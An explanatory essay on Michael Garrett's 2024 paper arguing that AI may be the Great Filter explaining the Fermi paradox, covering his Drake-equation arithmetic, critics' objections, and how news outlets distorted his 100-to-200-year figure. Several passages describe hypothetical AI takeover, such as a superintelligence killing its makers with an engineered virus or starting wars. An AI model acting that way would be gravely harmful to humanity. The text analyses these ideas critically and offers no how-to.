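# Michael Garrett's essay on AI and the Fermi paradox, and how the press covered it

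## What did Garrett's paper claim, and where does the figure of 200 years come from?

In 2024 the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that artificial intelligence may destroy most technical civilisations within about 200 years, before they can settle a second world, and that this may be why astronomers have never found any. He presented the idea in a five-page paper in *Acta Astronautica*, *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024), and then in an essay for general readers on The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research. News outlets then reported the idea, often claiming in headlines that humanity had 200 years left.

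Garrett is known for his work with radio telescopes. When the paper appeared, he was the first holder of the Sir Bernard Lovell chair of astrophysics at the University of Manchester and directed its Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, a group of 190 people whose observatory houses the Lovell Telescope. He still holds the chair, but the university's magazine calls him the centre's former director in *Science or just fiction* (2026). From 2007 to 2016 he ran ASTRON, the Netherlands Institute for Radio Astronomy, where he was responsible for the final design and construction of the LOFAR telescope, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Mike Garrett FRS*. He is also a senior figure in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The university reported in *Beyond Disclosure Day* (2026) that he chaired the group that rewrote the rules for announcing a detection, and that the International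 Academy of Astronautics has ratified them.

Garrett relies on other people's work on AI. His references include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, a BBC interview with Stephen Hawking, and a podcast with Yuval Harari.

### The silence and the filter

The puzzle behind the paper dates to a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the extraterrestrials were. Nobody knows what calculation he had in mind, if any, and the question stayed almost unknown until two authors independently rediscovered it in 1975, as Prantzos (2020) recounts in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*. The Galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and if even a small share of them gave rise to technical civilisations, some should have left a trace by now. The Fermi paradox is this tension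 between how likely alien civilisations seem and the absence of any sign of them. People differ on how strong the tension is, and Prantzos remarks that the number of stars impresses astronomers much more than it does evolutionary biologists.

A related term, the Great Silence, refers to the failure of searches so far to detect any alien technology. Astronomers look for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as radio transmissions or waste heat. Garrett cites searches that found none, including one of 11,680 stars with the Green Bank radio telescope, another of 97 nearby galaxies, and an infrared survey for civilisations with very large energy supplies.

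The economist Robin Hanson used the silence to argue about humanity's prospects. In *The Great Filter* (1998) he listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the stars: a suitable star system, a molecule that can reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, big-brained animals that use tools, humanity's current stage, and an explosion of colonisation. Among the billion trillion stars of the past universe, apparently nothing has completed all nine. At least one step must therefore be far harder than it looks, and Hanson called this barrier the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, in the origin of complex cells for instance, in which case humanity was lucky to get past it. But if the earlier steps were easy, the barrier must lie ahead. Evidence of extraterrestrials would suggest that they were easy, so Hanson concluded that it would probably be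 bad news.

If a barrier still lies ahead of us, something must stop nearly every civilisation at about our stage or soon after. Nuclear war and ecological collapse are old candidates. Garrett's candidate is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he describes in his essay, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, as AI that would surpass human intelligence and not be limited to human learning speeds. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) cite his paper as the standard reference for this option in *The Great Filter*, their review of where the concept stands after 25 years.

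Others had the idea before Garrett. At the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, scientists spent an afternoon discussing whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it, as the historian Rebecca Charbonneau (2024) describes in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*. Garrett cites two recent forerunners. M. Bennett connected superintelligence with the Fermi paradox in a 2021 conference paper, and Mark Bailey asked the question in Garrett's title a year before Garrett did, in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023). Bailey wrote for intelligence professionals and used the filter to argue that they should give more weight to human-made risks, including AI. Garrett's contribution was to build the idea into SETI calculations and attach a number of years to it.

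### The argument

Garrett's argument explains the silence only if disaster strikes civilisations before they spread to many worlds. After that, they would have had ages to be noticed, and no single disaster would be likely to finish them. Garrett states this condition most openly in the abstract of a later congress talk, *Silent Stars, Awakening Minds* (2024), where he says that to cut a civilisation's life short, the crisis has to come early in its technical growth, before it can expand sustainably beyond its own planetary system.

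He then argues that AI advances faster than space settlement. AI may improve faster still once it helps to design its own successors, while limits of energy, materials and the human body slow settlement. His references on Mars include both Elon Musk's plan for a multiplanetary species and a book by the astronomers Sylvia Ekström and Michel Mayor, with Javier Nombela, whose French title translates as "We will not live on Mars, or anywhere else". If AI outpaces settlement in every civilisation, each will have dangerous AI while all its members still live on one planet.

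Garrett argues that the danger begins before artificial superintelligence (ASI). Competing groups within a civilisation turn AI into a weapon and let it make decisions because it is fast, which risks a conflict that escalates beyond what anyone intended. Such a war could destroy both the civilisation and its machines. If the civilisation gets past that point, it faces ASI, which no longer needs its makers and may not aim to keep them alive. In this second scenario, the machines outlive the biological species.

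Garrett argues that settling several worlds would spread the risk. If one planet suffered a war or a hostile ASI, the others might survive, and settlements could learn from one another's mistakes with AI. But this protection would come too late if he is right that AI advances faster than space settlement.

A Great Filter also has to stop almost every civilisation, so Garrett needs to explain why civilisations with different biology and politics would all fail in the same way. In the talk's abstract, he says the pace of AI "may" lead biological civilisations to consistently underestimate how urgently they need to regulate it, and he extends the point to any other fast-moving technology. This is a suggestion about how societies behave, and Earth is its only example.

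He concludes from this that a technical civilisation typically lasts 100 to 200 years. In the paper's abstract, he gives the figure as "less than 200 years".

### The arithmetic

To get from that lifespan to an empty sky, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 as the agenda for the first scientific meeting on SETI. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals we could in principle pick up now:

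N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* defines the factors as follows.

- R is the number of suitable stars that form each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets per system with an environment fit for life.
- fl is the fraction of such planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence.
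- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology.
- L is how many years a civilisation goes on producing detectable signs.

Drake compared his equation to counting the students at a university by multiplying the number of freshmen who enter each year by the number of years a student stays. The terms before L give the number of new civilisations each year, and L corresponds to the length of a student's stay.

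Garrett takes a value of about 0.1 for the astronomical part, R × fp × ne, from Prantzos, who derived it from observations. The Galaxy has formed about 8 stars a year on average over its history. About a tenth of them have a suitable mass, and about a fifth of those have a roughly Earth-sized planet on a roughly Earth-like orbit. The product is 0.16, which Prantzos rounds to 0.1, or one habitable planet every ten years. He calls the planet fraction rather optimistic and expects any revision to be downwards, but by a factor of a few at most.

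Nobody has observed life on a second planet, and as Prantzos points out, the remaining fractions, fl × fi × fc, have no known lower limit. Garrett again uses 0.1 for their product, which means that one habitable planet in ten eventually produces a technical civilisation. He presents this as the optimistic choice. In a later paper with the same arithmetic, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), he notes that biologists suggest much smaller values.

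Multiply 0.1 by 0.1 and the Galaxy gains 0.01 civilisations a year, one per century. Hence

N ≈ 0.01 × L

and a lifespan of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the whole Galaxy at any moment. Since humanity counts as one of them, we would have at most about one contemporary. In the essay Garrett shortens the lifespan to less than 100 years, which takes N below 1. That sounds impossible, given that we exist, but Prantzos shows how to read it: an N of 0.5 would mean that the Galaxy contains a civilisation half of the time and none for the other half.

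The figure of 200 years is an input to the equation. Garrett could not have measured it, because no one has observed a civilisation end. He inferred it from his scenario, in which AI becomes lethal within a century or two of a civilisation's technical beginnings and settling other worlds takes longer. He later called it a "proposed timeframe". The number does not depend much on AI. The astronomer Seth Shostak, who wrote the SETI Institute page and last updated it in 2021, mentions people who put L at "merely a century or two" because they believe humanity is bent on destroying itself. Drake preferred 10,000 years, and Shostak comments that there is little basis for estimating L at all.

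In the equation, L is how long a civilisation communicates by radio, and Prantzos warns that people sometimes mistake it for the civilisation's total lifetime. The count begins when a civilisation becomes detectable, which for Earth was somewhat less than a century before Shostak wrote. An L of 200 years would leave humanity a good deal less than 200 years from today, and an L of 100 would leave it very little. Garrett's range describes a typical civilisation, though, and he did not present it as a prediction of when ours will end.

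Garrett claims only that such values of L, put into an optimistic Drake equation, are consistent with the null results of the searches, and they certainly are. If there were one other transmitter among 100 billion stars, a survey of 11,680 stars would almost surely miss it. Prantzos's formula for average spacing puts two civilisations in the Galaxy's disc about 57,000 light-years apart, so a signal from one would reach the other tens of thousands of years after its senders had gone.

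However, consistency is a weak test here. Drake estimated that there were 10,000 civilisations, and if they were scattered at random among the stars, the same survey would very probably have missed all of them too. Prantzos also notes that different inputs can produce the same N. If only one habitable planet in 100,000 ever produces a technical civilisation, and each civilisation then broadcasts for a million years, N is 1, just as it is with Garrett's lower figure, without AI destroying anyone. The silence fits both cases, and the equation gives no reason to prefer a short L to rare life, so any support for the 200 years must come from the scenario itself.

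### What Garrett recommends, and how the paper came out

Garrett calls for rapid, worldwide regulation of AI and for faster progress towards a multiplanetary society, so that one disaster cannot end the species. He suggests that the persistence of intelligent and conscious life in the universe could depend on such measures. Yet he considers effective global regulation very difficult, if not impossible. The policies he considered were a White House blueprint, interim rules from China's internet regulator and a European digital strategy, and he cites a report in *Nature* on how nations' approaches were diverging. Settling other worlds would not solve the problem quickly either, since the filter depends on settlement being slow.

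*Acta Astronautica* published the paper in volume 219, pages 731 to 735, dated 1 June 2024. It was already public by 15 April, when Keith Cowing (2024) posted a notice of *Is Artificial Intelligence The Great Filter* on the website Astrobiology. Garrett also put a free copy on the preprint server arXiv.

Each page of that copy has the number IAC-23-A4.2.3 at its foot, which has caused some confusion because it suggests a paper for the International Astronautical Congress of October 2023. But the third talk in that session was a progress report on the announcement rules by Oliver, Denning and colleagues (2023), *Revising the SETI Post-Detection Protocols for the 2020s and Beyond*, with Garrett as a co-author, and the International Astronautical Federation's programme for *SETI 2* (2023) lists nothing by him on AI as a filter. The same number is at the foot of his 2025 paper, so he most likely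 reused an old template. He gave a congress talk on the subject, *Silent Stars, Awakening Minds*, on 15 October 2024, several months after the journal had published the paper. The talk's abstract includes the figure of 100 to 200 years and the call for global regulation, but not the call to settle other worlds.

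## What does the essay in The Conversation say, and does its argument hold?

The Conversation had published Garrett's essay by 9 May 2024, when the Indian news agency PTI and the technology site Stuff (2024) both ran copies of it. The journal paper had been public for more than three weeks by then. Garrett condensed the paper's five pages and about sixty references into an essay that takes a few minutes to read, and parts of the argument changed in the process.

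### The argument in order

Garrett opens his essay in The Conversation with the prospect of ASI and asks whether it might be "a formidable bottleneck" for every civilisation. He believes it could be the Great Filter because, as he also argues in the paper, AI advances faster than our ability to control it or to settle the Solar System.

In his military example of how a civilisation might end, nations cede power to autonomous AI systems that compete against each other, and the fighting kills and destroys on an unprecedented scale. It could destroy the whole civilisation, "including the AI systems themselves". The argument depends heavily on the AI systems being destroyed too, because we might be able to detect machines that outlived their makers.

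Garrett then estimates that a technological civilisation typically lasts "less than 100 years". He puts this figure into optimistic versions of the Drake equation and gets "only a handful of intelligent civilisations" in the Galaxy at any time. He adds that their technology would be hard to detect if it is as modest as ours.

The rest of the essay is about policy. Garrett calls his research a "wake-up call" for regulating AI, including military systems. But he has limited faith in regulation, because he thinks rogue organisations would be hard to control even if every country agreed to strict rules. He also wants more resources for making humanity multiplanetary, a goal that he says lay dormant after Apollo until private companies revived it.

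Garrett worries most about military AI. He says people already hand power to capable systems because the systems do useful tasks faster, and governments are reluctant to regulate AI because it offers strategic advantages, as "recently and devastatingly demonstrated in Gaza". He does not name the systems he means. He thinks we are close to a point where autonomous weapons operate beyond ethical limits and sidestep international law, and where one side's search for a tactical advantage could set off a rapid escalation that nobody intended.

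Garrett ends hopefully, saying that humanity could still become an enduring interstellar civilisation and that he would like it to reach the stars as "a species that learned to thrive alongside AI".

### What changed from the paper

Garrett gives a shorter lifespan in the essay than in his paper, where it is 100 to 200 years. He counts from 1960, when humanity became able to send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimate for the arrival of ASI on Earth. That makes 80 years, hence the essay's "less than 100".

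Neither date is firm. The SETI Institute counts Earth as detectable from somewhat less than a century before 2021, and starting there would bring the total to roughly 100 years or more. The end date matters more, because Garrett stops counting when ASI arrives and so assumes that a civilisation falls silent more or less at once. The paper's range allows a civilisation to live alongside ASI for a century before anything goes wrong. Taken literally, his count had 16 years left when he published the essay, although he does not present 2040 as the date of humanity's end.

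The new lifespan also does not fit the "handful". The paper's formula, N ≈ 0.01 × L, gives

0.01 × 80 = 0.8

civilisations, and humanity is included in the count. To get five civilisations out of an 80-year lifespan, the Galaxy would have to produce them about six times as fast as Garrett's optimistic values allow. The word probably comes from the paper's conclusions, where he writes of "only a handful" of civilisations if ASI limits their lifespan to "a few hundred years". Three hundred years would give N = 3, which is a small handful. He seems to have kept the word and shortened the lifespan.

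In the essay, Garrett leaves out most of a caveat about biology that he gives in the paper. The paper says that astronomers often assume highly optimistic values for the chances of life, intelligence and technology, while biologists suggest values "many orders of magnitude smaller". The essay keeps only the word "optimistic". A general reader could not guess from it that the biologists' values would leave the Galaxy almost empty whether or not AI is dangerous.

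The essay also changes the disaster. The paper describes both a war that destroys makers and machines together and an ASI that eliminates its makers, for instance with an engineered virus. In the essay, Garrett leaves out the virus and emphasizes the war between AI systems. The war suits a Great Filter better, since neither makers nor machines survive to be detected. But it does not require superintelligence, so the essay combines a scenario about military AI with a timeline for reaching ASI.

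The essay leaves out other material from the paper, with little effect on the argument. In the paper, Garrett considers whether hybrids of people and machines might give an ASI a reason to keep biological beings around, and thinks they would not. He also suggests using distant outposts to test advanced AI in isolation, and advises SETI researchers to build instruments that watch much more of the sky at once.

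The essay's claim is also weaker than the paper's. In the paper's scenario "almost all technical civilisations collapse", while in the essay "many civilisations could falter". The weaker claim is easier to defend as a statement about AI, but it explains the silence less well, because a Great Filter has to stop nearly every civilisation.

### Would the machines survive?

If an ASI kills its makers and carries on, their planet still has a technical civilisation on it. This objection predates Garrett's paper. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, took it from an aside by Robin Hanson, who wrote that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis reasoned that a hostile AI spreading in pursuit of its own goals is the kind of expanding, lasting life that the Great Filter is supposed to prevent. If many civilisations had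 produced one, we would see these AIs spreading across the universe, or they would already have wiped us out.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?*, a 2024 post on the space blog Centauri Dreams, raises the same question about Garrett's paper. A window of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations, but the machines that replace them could explore whole planetary systems and beyond, and searches for technosignatures ought to pick up some of that activity. Wilman and colleagues, who also name Garrett, accept that ASI may threaten humanity within a few centuries, but find the implications for the Fermi paradox "less clear-cut". Researchers have often suggested that any aliens we meet will be machines, and whether an ASI would endanger itself as well as its makers is more speculative.

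Garrett anticipated some of this in his paper, where he agrees that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He points out that astronomers have found no civilisations that span stellar systems or galaxies, known as Kardashev Type II and Type III. He concludes that they are very rare or do not exist, and that this reinforces the idea of a filter that stops technical civilisations within a few centuries.

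That works for the war, in which machines and makers die together, but not for the virus. On Garrett's own account, an ASI that has killed its makers and survived is well equipped to spread, so the absence of spreading machines is evidence that this has seldom happened. For the virus scenario to fit, something would have to destroy the ASI afterwards, and the only mechanism he describes for destroying both sides is a war that comes before ASI exists. The absence of machines suggests that something stops civilisations or prevents them from arising, but it is not evidence that AI is the cause.

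The earth scientist Craig Walton reaches a similar conclusion in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*. He argues that AI can explain the silence if it destroys itself as well as its creators, and that otherwise humanity is probably the first species in the Galaxy to get this far. He finds it contrived to suppose that machines regularly wipe out their makers and then destroy themselves before they spread.

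Walton was answering a different proposal, in which the machines survive but do not expand. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio make this proposal in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, published in Scientific American. They argue that natural selection favoured aggression and expansion in living things to some extent but will not shape machines, which might last a billion years leading "quiet, contemplative lives". Walton doubts that machines could escape selection for long. Copies of an AI around different stars could not stay synchronised, because no message travels faster than light, so they would diverge, compete and evolve. Only an AI that never expanded could avoid this, and he thinks an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators is unlikely to hold back from expanding.

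The cost of expansion matters here, and Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that it would be low. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collector in space near Earth would gather in a few hours. At that speed, it could cross the Galaxy's disc in about ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Ivliev expresses the decision to send backups to other stars as a simple inequality:

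pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, that a catastrophe ends a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the probes would use. Because c is so small, some civilisations would surely find the backups worthwhile. One old civilisation could seed a large region, so an explanation that requires all of them to stay at home rests on a strong assumption.

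But Ivliev also expects sensible machines to expand quietly, using small probes that stay dormant for long periods and give off little heat. Telescopes that look for the waste heat of whole galaxies would miss them. This weakens Garrett's reply, because the absence of Type II and Type III civilisations would then show only that nobody is expanding conspicuously. Garrett later moved towards an explanation in which civilisations survive but become hard to detect.

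Ivliev still thinks a filter is likely, because even quiet visitors should have left some trace within our reach by now. He puts it slightly later than Garrett does, before a civilisation can run industry in space that expands itself with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this stage. AI could stop civilisations from reaching it, but so could many other things.

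Machines could also vanish without a war. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that populations shrink to nothing and that their machines, which never become conscious and remain tools, stop working once their owners die out. That would leave the sky silent, but it contradicts Garrett's picture of an ASI that no longer needs anyone.

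### How much can the silence show?

The failed searches fit rare, long-lived civilisations as well as they fit Garrett's short-lived ones. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, go further and argue that no paradox remains once people are honest about how little they know. They use a toy example in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance that a star produces intelligent life. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion. Among 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and an empty Galaxy is practically impossible. But if you draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the Galaxy comes out empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

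They then did something similar with published estimates of the real Drake factors, mixing values from different researchers at random. The median result was 100 civilisations in the Galaxy, but 30 per cent of the results were below one. So even if we accept these estimates, which lean towards optimism, we shouldn't be very surprised to find the Galaxy empty.

Garrett enters single values for the biological terms and lets L explain the silence, which is the approach Sandberg and colleagues object to. They estimate that L could be anywhere from 50 years to ten billion, a range of about eight powers of ten. Their range for the fraction of planets where life begins spans 200 powers of ten. Because the biology is so uncertain, the silence gives little reason to think L is short, and they conclude that pessimism about humanity's survival based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded.

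But nobody has shown that intelligent life is rare. One influential argument that it is rare is the "hard steps" model, in which intelligence depends on several very improbable evolutionary transitions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) makes substantial arguments against that model. If those arguments are right, a barrier in our future becomes somewhat more plausible, but it need not be AI. Wilman and colleagues observe that other home-grown threats, such as nuclear war, climate change or pandemics, could have much the same result as Garrett's ASI.

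Garrett also weakens his own evidence. He says in the paper that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. Stronger directed signals could cross interstellar distances, but present telescopes cover so little of the sky at once that they would probably miss them if there were only a few senders. He is right, so the searches would have found nothing under a wide range of assumptions.

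### From one planet to all of them

Everything Garrett knows about civilisations and AI comes from Earth. He openly assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy and that AI, and later ASI, develop naturally early in their history. He considers it probable that all of them will badly misjudge the effects of AI. The Centauri Dreams post objects to the word "probable", calling it "so soaked in our own outlook", and questions whether we could understand what an alien values. One reader commented that Garrett seems to assume his conclusion and fit the evidence to it.

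More of the argument applies beyond Earth than this suggests, since the limits of energy and materials that slow space settlement would exist anywhere. But other civilizations might not have rival nations, a desire for autonomous weapons or slow regulators. A species with a single government, or one that thinks more slowly and plans further ahead, could have the same computers and rockets but a different history.

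Even rare exceptions of this kind would undermine the explanation. Sandberg and colleagues note that if "only 99%" of civilisations destroyed themselves, that would do little to resolve the paradox. In Garrett's formula, L is an average, so a few long-lived survivors can dominate it. If 99 civilisations in 100 last 150 years and the other lasts a million, the average is about 10,000 years, and N is about 100 instead of one or two. N would stay at two or three only if no more than about one civilisation in 10,000 survived that long. Garrett gives reasons to think that AI is dangerous, but none that would justify assuming a failure rate of 99.99 per cent among unknown species.

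Garrett also oversimplifies the race between AI and settlement. He says in the paper that AI will probably be a key tool for becoming multiplanetary, so faster AI could also mean faster settlement. And a second planet protects a species only if the danger stays on the first one. In a war it may, at least if the settlements stay out of the fighting. But another reader of the Centauri Dreams post pointed out that a superintelligent AI could reach a colony before the settlers did, since machines tolerate acceleration that would kill a human crew.

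## How did the press report the claim, and what did headlines change?

Most people who learned of Garrett's claim in 2024 did so from news reports, which began about a month before his essay appeared. Few reporters mentioned the objections to his argument. Several seem to have worked only from another reporter's account, not from the paper.

### How the story spread in April

The earliest report seems to be Evan Gough's *Does the Rise of AI Explain the Great Silence in the Universe?* on the astronomy site Universe Today. Its exact date is uncertain, but Science Times published a close paraphrase of it without credit on 9 April 2024, so the paper was public at least six days before Keith Cowing posted his notice. The Japanese site Gigazine linked to Gough's article in its own piece on 10 April, and UNILAD Tech also covered the story that month.

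ScienceAlert, a popular science site, reprinted Gough's article almost word for word and credited Universe Today at the foot. It replaced Gough's title, which was a question, with *AI Could Explain Why We're Not Meeting Any Aliens, Wild Study Proposes*. On 14 April the technology forum Slashdot posted an excerpt from the reprint under exactly the same headline, and the post drew 315 comments.

Other outlets borrowed from Gough less openly. BroBible, an American sport and pop culture site, did name him when it quoted his explanation of the Great Filter. The Indian broadcaster NDTV named nobody, but its remark about Stephen Hawking shows that it used Gough. Garrett's paper cites Hawking's 2014 warning that AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Gough added a warning from a 2017 interview with *Wired*, in which Hawking feared that AI "may replace humans altogether". NDTV reported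 that Hawking warned of AI "potentially replacing humanity altogether", and it repeated Gough's other points in the same order.

Paraphrasing also introduced errors. Gough suggested that the arrival of AI and then ASI "could be universal", meaning that every technical species might go through it, which is what a Great Filter requires. Science Times wrote that ASI "could become universal with the advent of AI", which sounds more like a machine spreading everywhere. The same article defines abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, as the emergence of life "from death".

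Some reporters read the paper, or at least quoted parts of it that Gough had not. James Felton wrote about it for the popular science site IFLScience on 12 April, and Advanced Science News covered it the same day. The German technology site Basic Thinking (2024) followed on 14 April, but mistakenly gave the journal's name as ScienceDirect, which is the website where the publisher hosts its journals. The Debrief, an American site that often covers defence and unexplained phenomena, quoted the paper at length. The space reporter Leonard David spoke to Garrett.

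The idea was also familiar from Al-Sibai's *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying "Great Filter"*, which had covered Mark Bailey's version of it for the technology site Futurism. Unlike Bailey's paper, Garrett's gave reporters a specific number of years.

The claim spread mostly on science and technology sites. No British or American national newspaper appears to have reported it in 2024, nor does *Popular Mechanics*, an American magazine that often covers such subjects. NDTV was probably the largest news organisation to write its own report.

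### Garrett's own words in May

Once the essay appeared in May, editors could reprint it instead of having a reporter cover the claim, because The Conversation publishes under a Creative Commons licence that lets other outlets republish its articles free of charge. PTI and Stuff ran the essay, as did ScienceAlert, Space.com, the South African site TechCentral and the newspaper The Namibian, which used the headline *AI may be to blame for failure to make contact*.

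These copies served readers better than most of the April reports. Garrett writes in the first person, so the copies kept phrases such as "I believe" and "I estimate", which made clear that his figure for the lifespan of civilizations was an estimate. Space.com also marked the piece as opinion by filing it under "Expert Voices: Op-Ed & Insights".

The essay's timeline, from 1960 to 2040, is more alarming than the paper's. Yet the headlines at PTI, Space.com, EarthSky and The Namibian all raise the possibility that AI is to blame for the silence, and none mentions 2040 or any number of years. ScienceAlert had reported in April that a technical civilisation typically lasts less than 200 years. The essay it later published puts the figure at less than 100, and neither article explains the difference.

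The astronomy site EarthSky republished the essay on 16 May as *Is AI to blame for our failure to find alien civilizations?*, with subheadings added and long sentences split in two. The splits changed the meaning in places. Garrett wrote of AI "making much more rapid progress" than our ability to control it or to settle the Solar System. In the EarthSky version, AI "could make" such progress, which turns a claim about the present into a possibility. Garrett also left open who would do the killing if nations ceded power to competing AI systems. EarthSky's version reads "They could use those military capabilities", where "they" could mean the nations or the AI systems.

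Science Times published a second article on 10 May, based on the essay, and again presented the hypothesis as new. The article left out the first half of the paper's title and changed Garrett's "self-amplifying" AI to "self-implying". Although Science Times was the least careful outlet with its wording, it avoided the most common mistake because neither of its articles gives a number of years.

By August some writers were treating the essay as the original source of the hypothesis. DailyAI's *A new thesis for the Fermi Paradox* described the hypothesis as "recently proposed in an essay" by Garrett.

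### What became of the 200 years

The paper's figure for L, 100 to 200 years, is measured from when a civilisation becomes detectable. Several reporters repeated the figure but measured it from a different starting point.

The best-known kind of headline counts the typical lifetime of a civilisation from today, which turns it into a deadline for humanity. An example is BroBible's headline about a scientist who gives us "Less Than 200 Years Before AI Has The Ability To Kill Us All". Read literally, this headline also changes what happens at the end, because it gives AI up to 200 years to become capable of killing us, whereas the article's first sentence has civilisation dying out within that time. Further down, the article quotes Garrett's sentence about the "typical longevity" of a technical civilisation, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake.

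Other articles counted a civilisation's remaining lifespan from when it adopts AI. The Debrief's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Doom Humanity and Explain We Haven't Found Alien Civilizations* gives civilisations 100 to 200 years "once they adopt AI". Felton's *New Solution To The Fermi Paradox Suggests The Great Filter Is Nearly Upon Us* (2024) has almost the same sentence, but counts from "widespread use". The wording is so close that one may have drawn on the other.

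NDTV reported that the development of ASI might lead to extinction "within 200 years if left unchecked", which most readers would take to mean within 200 years of ASI's arrival. 21stCenTech's *Could The Reason We Are Finding No Extraterrestrials Out There Be AI?* has the strangest version, giving 200 years as the time AI needs to overtake biological intelligence. Garrett expected AI to do that within a few decades.

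The start date makes a large difference to the end date:

| Where the count starts | Length in years | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, in Garrett's essay | 80 | 2040 |
| 1960, with the paper's range | 100 to 200 | 2060 to 2160 |
| 2024, as a countdown from the headlines | 100 to 200 | 2124 to 2224 |

Counting from the widespread adoption of AI gives nearly the same result as the countdown in the headlines, if adoption began with the chatbots of the early 2020s. Although the headlines were alarming, their dates are 64 years later than the paper's range when that range is counted from 1960, and their latest date is 184 years after the one in the essay.

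The error is like telling a 64-year-old that they have 80 years left because people typically live to 80. Telling them they will die in exactly 16 years would be just as wrong, because a typical lifetime does not determine when a particular person will die. Correcting the arithmetic would therefore make the headlines gloomier, but they still would not be predictions that Garrett made.

### Other changes

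Reporters also presented a hypothesis as a finding. Gigazine's piece includes the words "all advanced civilizations have been destroyed by AI". Garrett's paper describes a scenario that "suggests that almost all" of them collapse, and it assumes that such civilisations exist. According to Basic Thinking, a scientist from Manchester explains how AI threatens extraterrestrial life as well as humanity, although extraterrestrial life may not exist. Felton's headline is milder because it uses "suggests", and in his first sentence he writes only that the filter "may" lie in our near future.

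Two of the dangers in the coverage came from a reporter, Gough, who wrote that an ASI could rid itself of biological life by engineering a virus, disrupting food production and distribution, making a nuclear power plant melt down, or starting wars. Only the virus comes from Garrett's account of ASI. Universe Today does not separate Garrett's example from Gough's, although Gough immediately adds that nobody really knows, because this is "uncharted territory". ScienceAlert reprinted the list unchanged.

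The wars in that list matter more to the argument than the power plant does. Garrett's war comes before ASI and destroys the machines along with their makers. Gough leaves this scenario out and has the ASI start the wars itself. His readers get only the version in which the machine kills its makers and survives, which is the least able to explain why we see no signs of alien intelligence. Felton and The Debrief both quote Garrett's passage about the earlier war. Advanced Science News' *Could AI be the reason we haven't encountered alien civilizations?* (2024) also mentions the escalation, but attributes it to the weaponisation of superintelligence.

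Some additions were harmless. Felton illustrated the value of distant outposts with an AI that wrecks a planet to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI risk that does not appear in the paper. Gough suggested spreading humanity across planets "around multiple stars", which goes further than Garrett, who discusses separate worlds and hopes for a lasting presence in our own Solar System. Gough's wording makes Garrett's remedy look far more remote than it is, since even the nearest star beyond the Sun is thousands of times farther away than the outermost planet.

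BroBible replaced ASI with "General Artificial Intelligence" and took a definition from an AI company's website, which says general AI has abilities "equivalent to, or even surpassing" those of humans. Garrett's second danger depends on an intelligence far beyond ours that no longer needs us, so a machine that only equals a person might not pose that danger.

### How much of this came from the paper?

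In his conclusions, Garrett applies the figure directly to humanity, writing that timescales of 100 to 200 years underscore the need for "our own technical civilization" to control AI. He has "little doubt" that AI presents a massive challenge to our longevity, and he considers the spread of autonomous weapons to rogue nations "surely inevitable". A reporter who had read only those pages could honestly write "Could Doom Humanity", and The Debrief's headline summarizes them fairly.

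The confusion about when the 100 to 200 years begin also starts in the paper. Garrett writes that civilisations collapse "on timescales set by their wide-spread adoption of AI", and in the next sentence he gives 100 to 200 years as the value of L. A reader who did not know the Drake equation well would naturally connect the two, as Felton and The Debrief did. The paper doesn't give a starting year for Earth either. Garrett gave one, 1960, only in the essay, which came out weeks after the April reports.

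Gough's wording falls between the paper's and that of the worst headlines. He asked where humanity stands "if we face a 200-year constraint" and if ASI is the reason for it. This keeps both conditions but turns a typical lifetime for civilizations into a constraint on humanity. BroBible's headline includes the 200 years but neither condition. Its writer knew Gough's article but also quoted the paper's abstract, so he may have arrived at the headline's claim independently.

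Advanced Science News calls the paper "sensational" but describes it sensibly. Its article says that AI "might" explain the silence, keeps the paper's 200 years as a typical longevity, and calls the hostile ASI a "worst-case scenario". It is less careful with Garrett's pessimism. After his remark that a global framework for regulation will be "challenging", the article adds "But not impossible", while the paper calls regulation "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". The article also quotes Garrett as saying that "[this thought experiment]" helps us to think about our future. The editors substituted that phrase for his word "SETI", though it describes the paper well.

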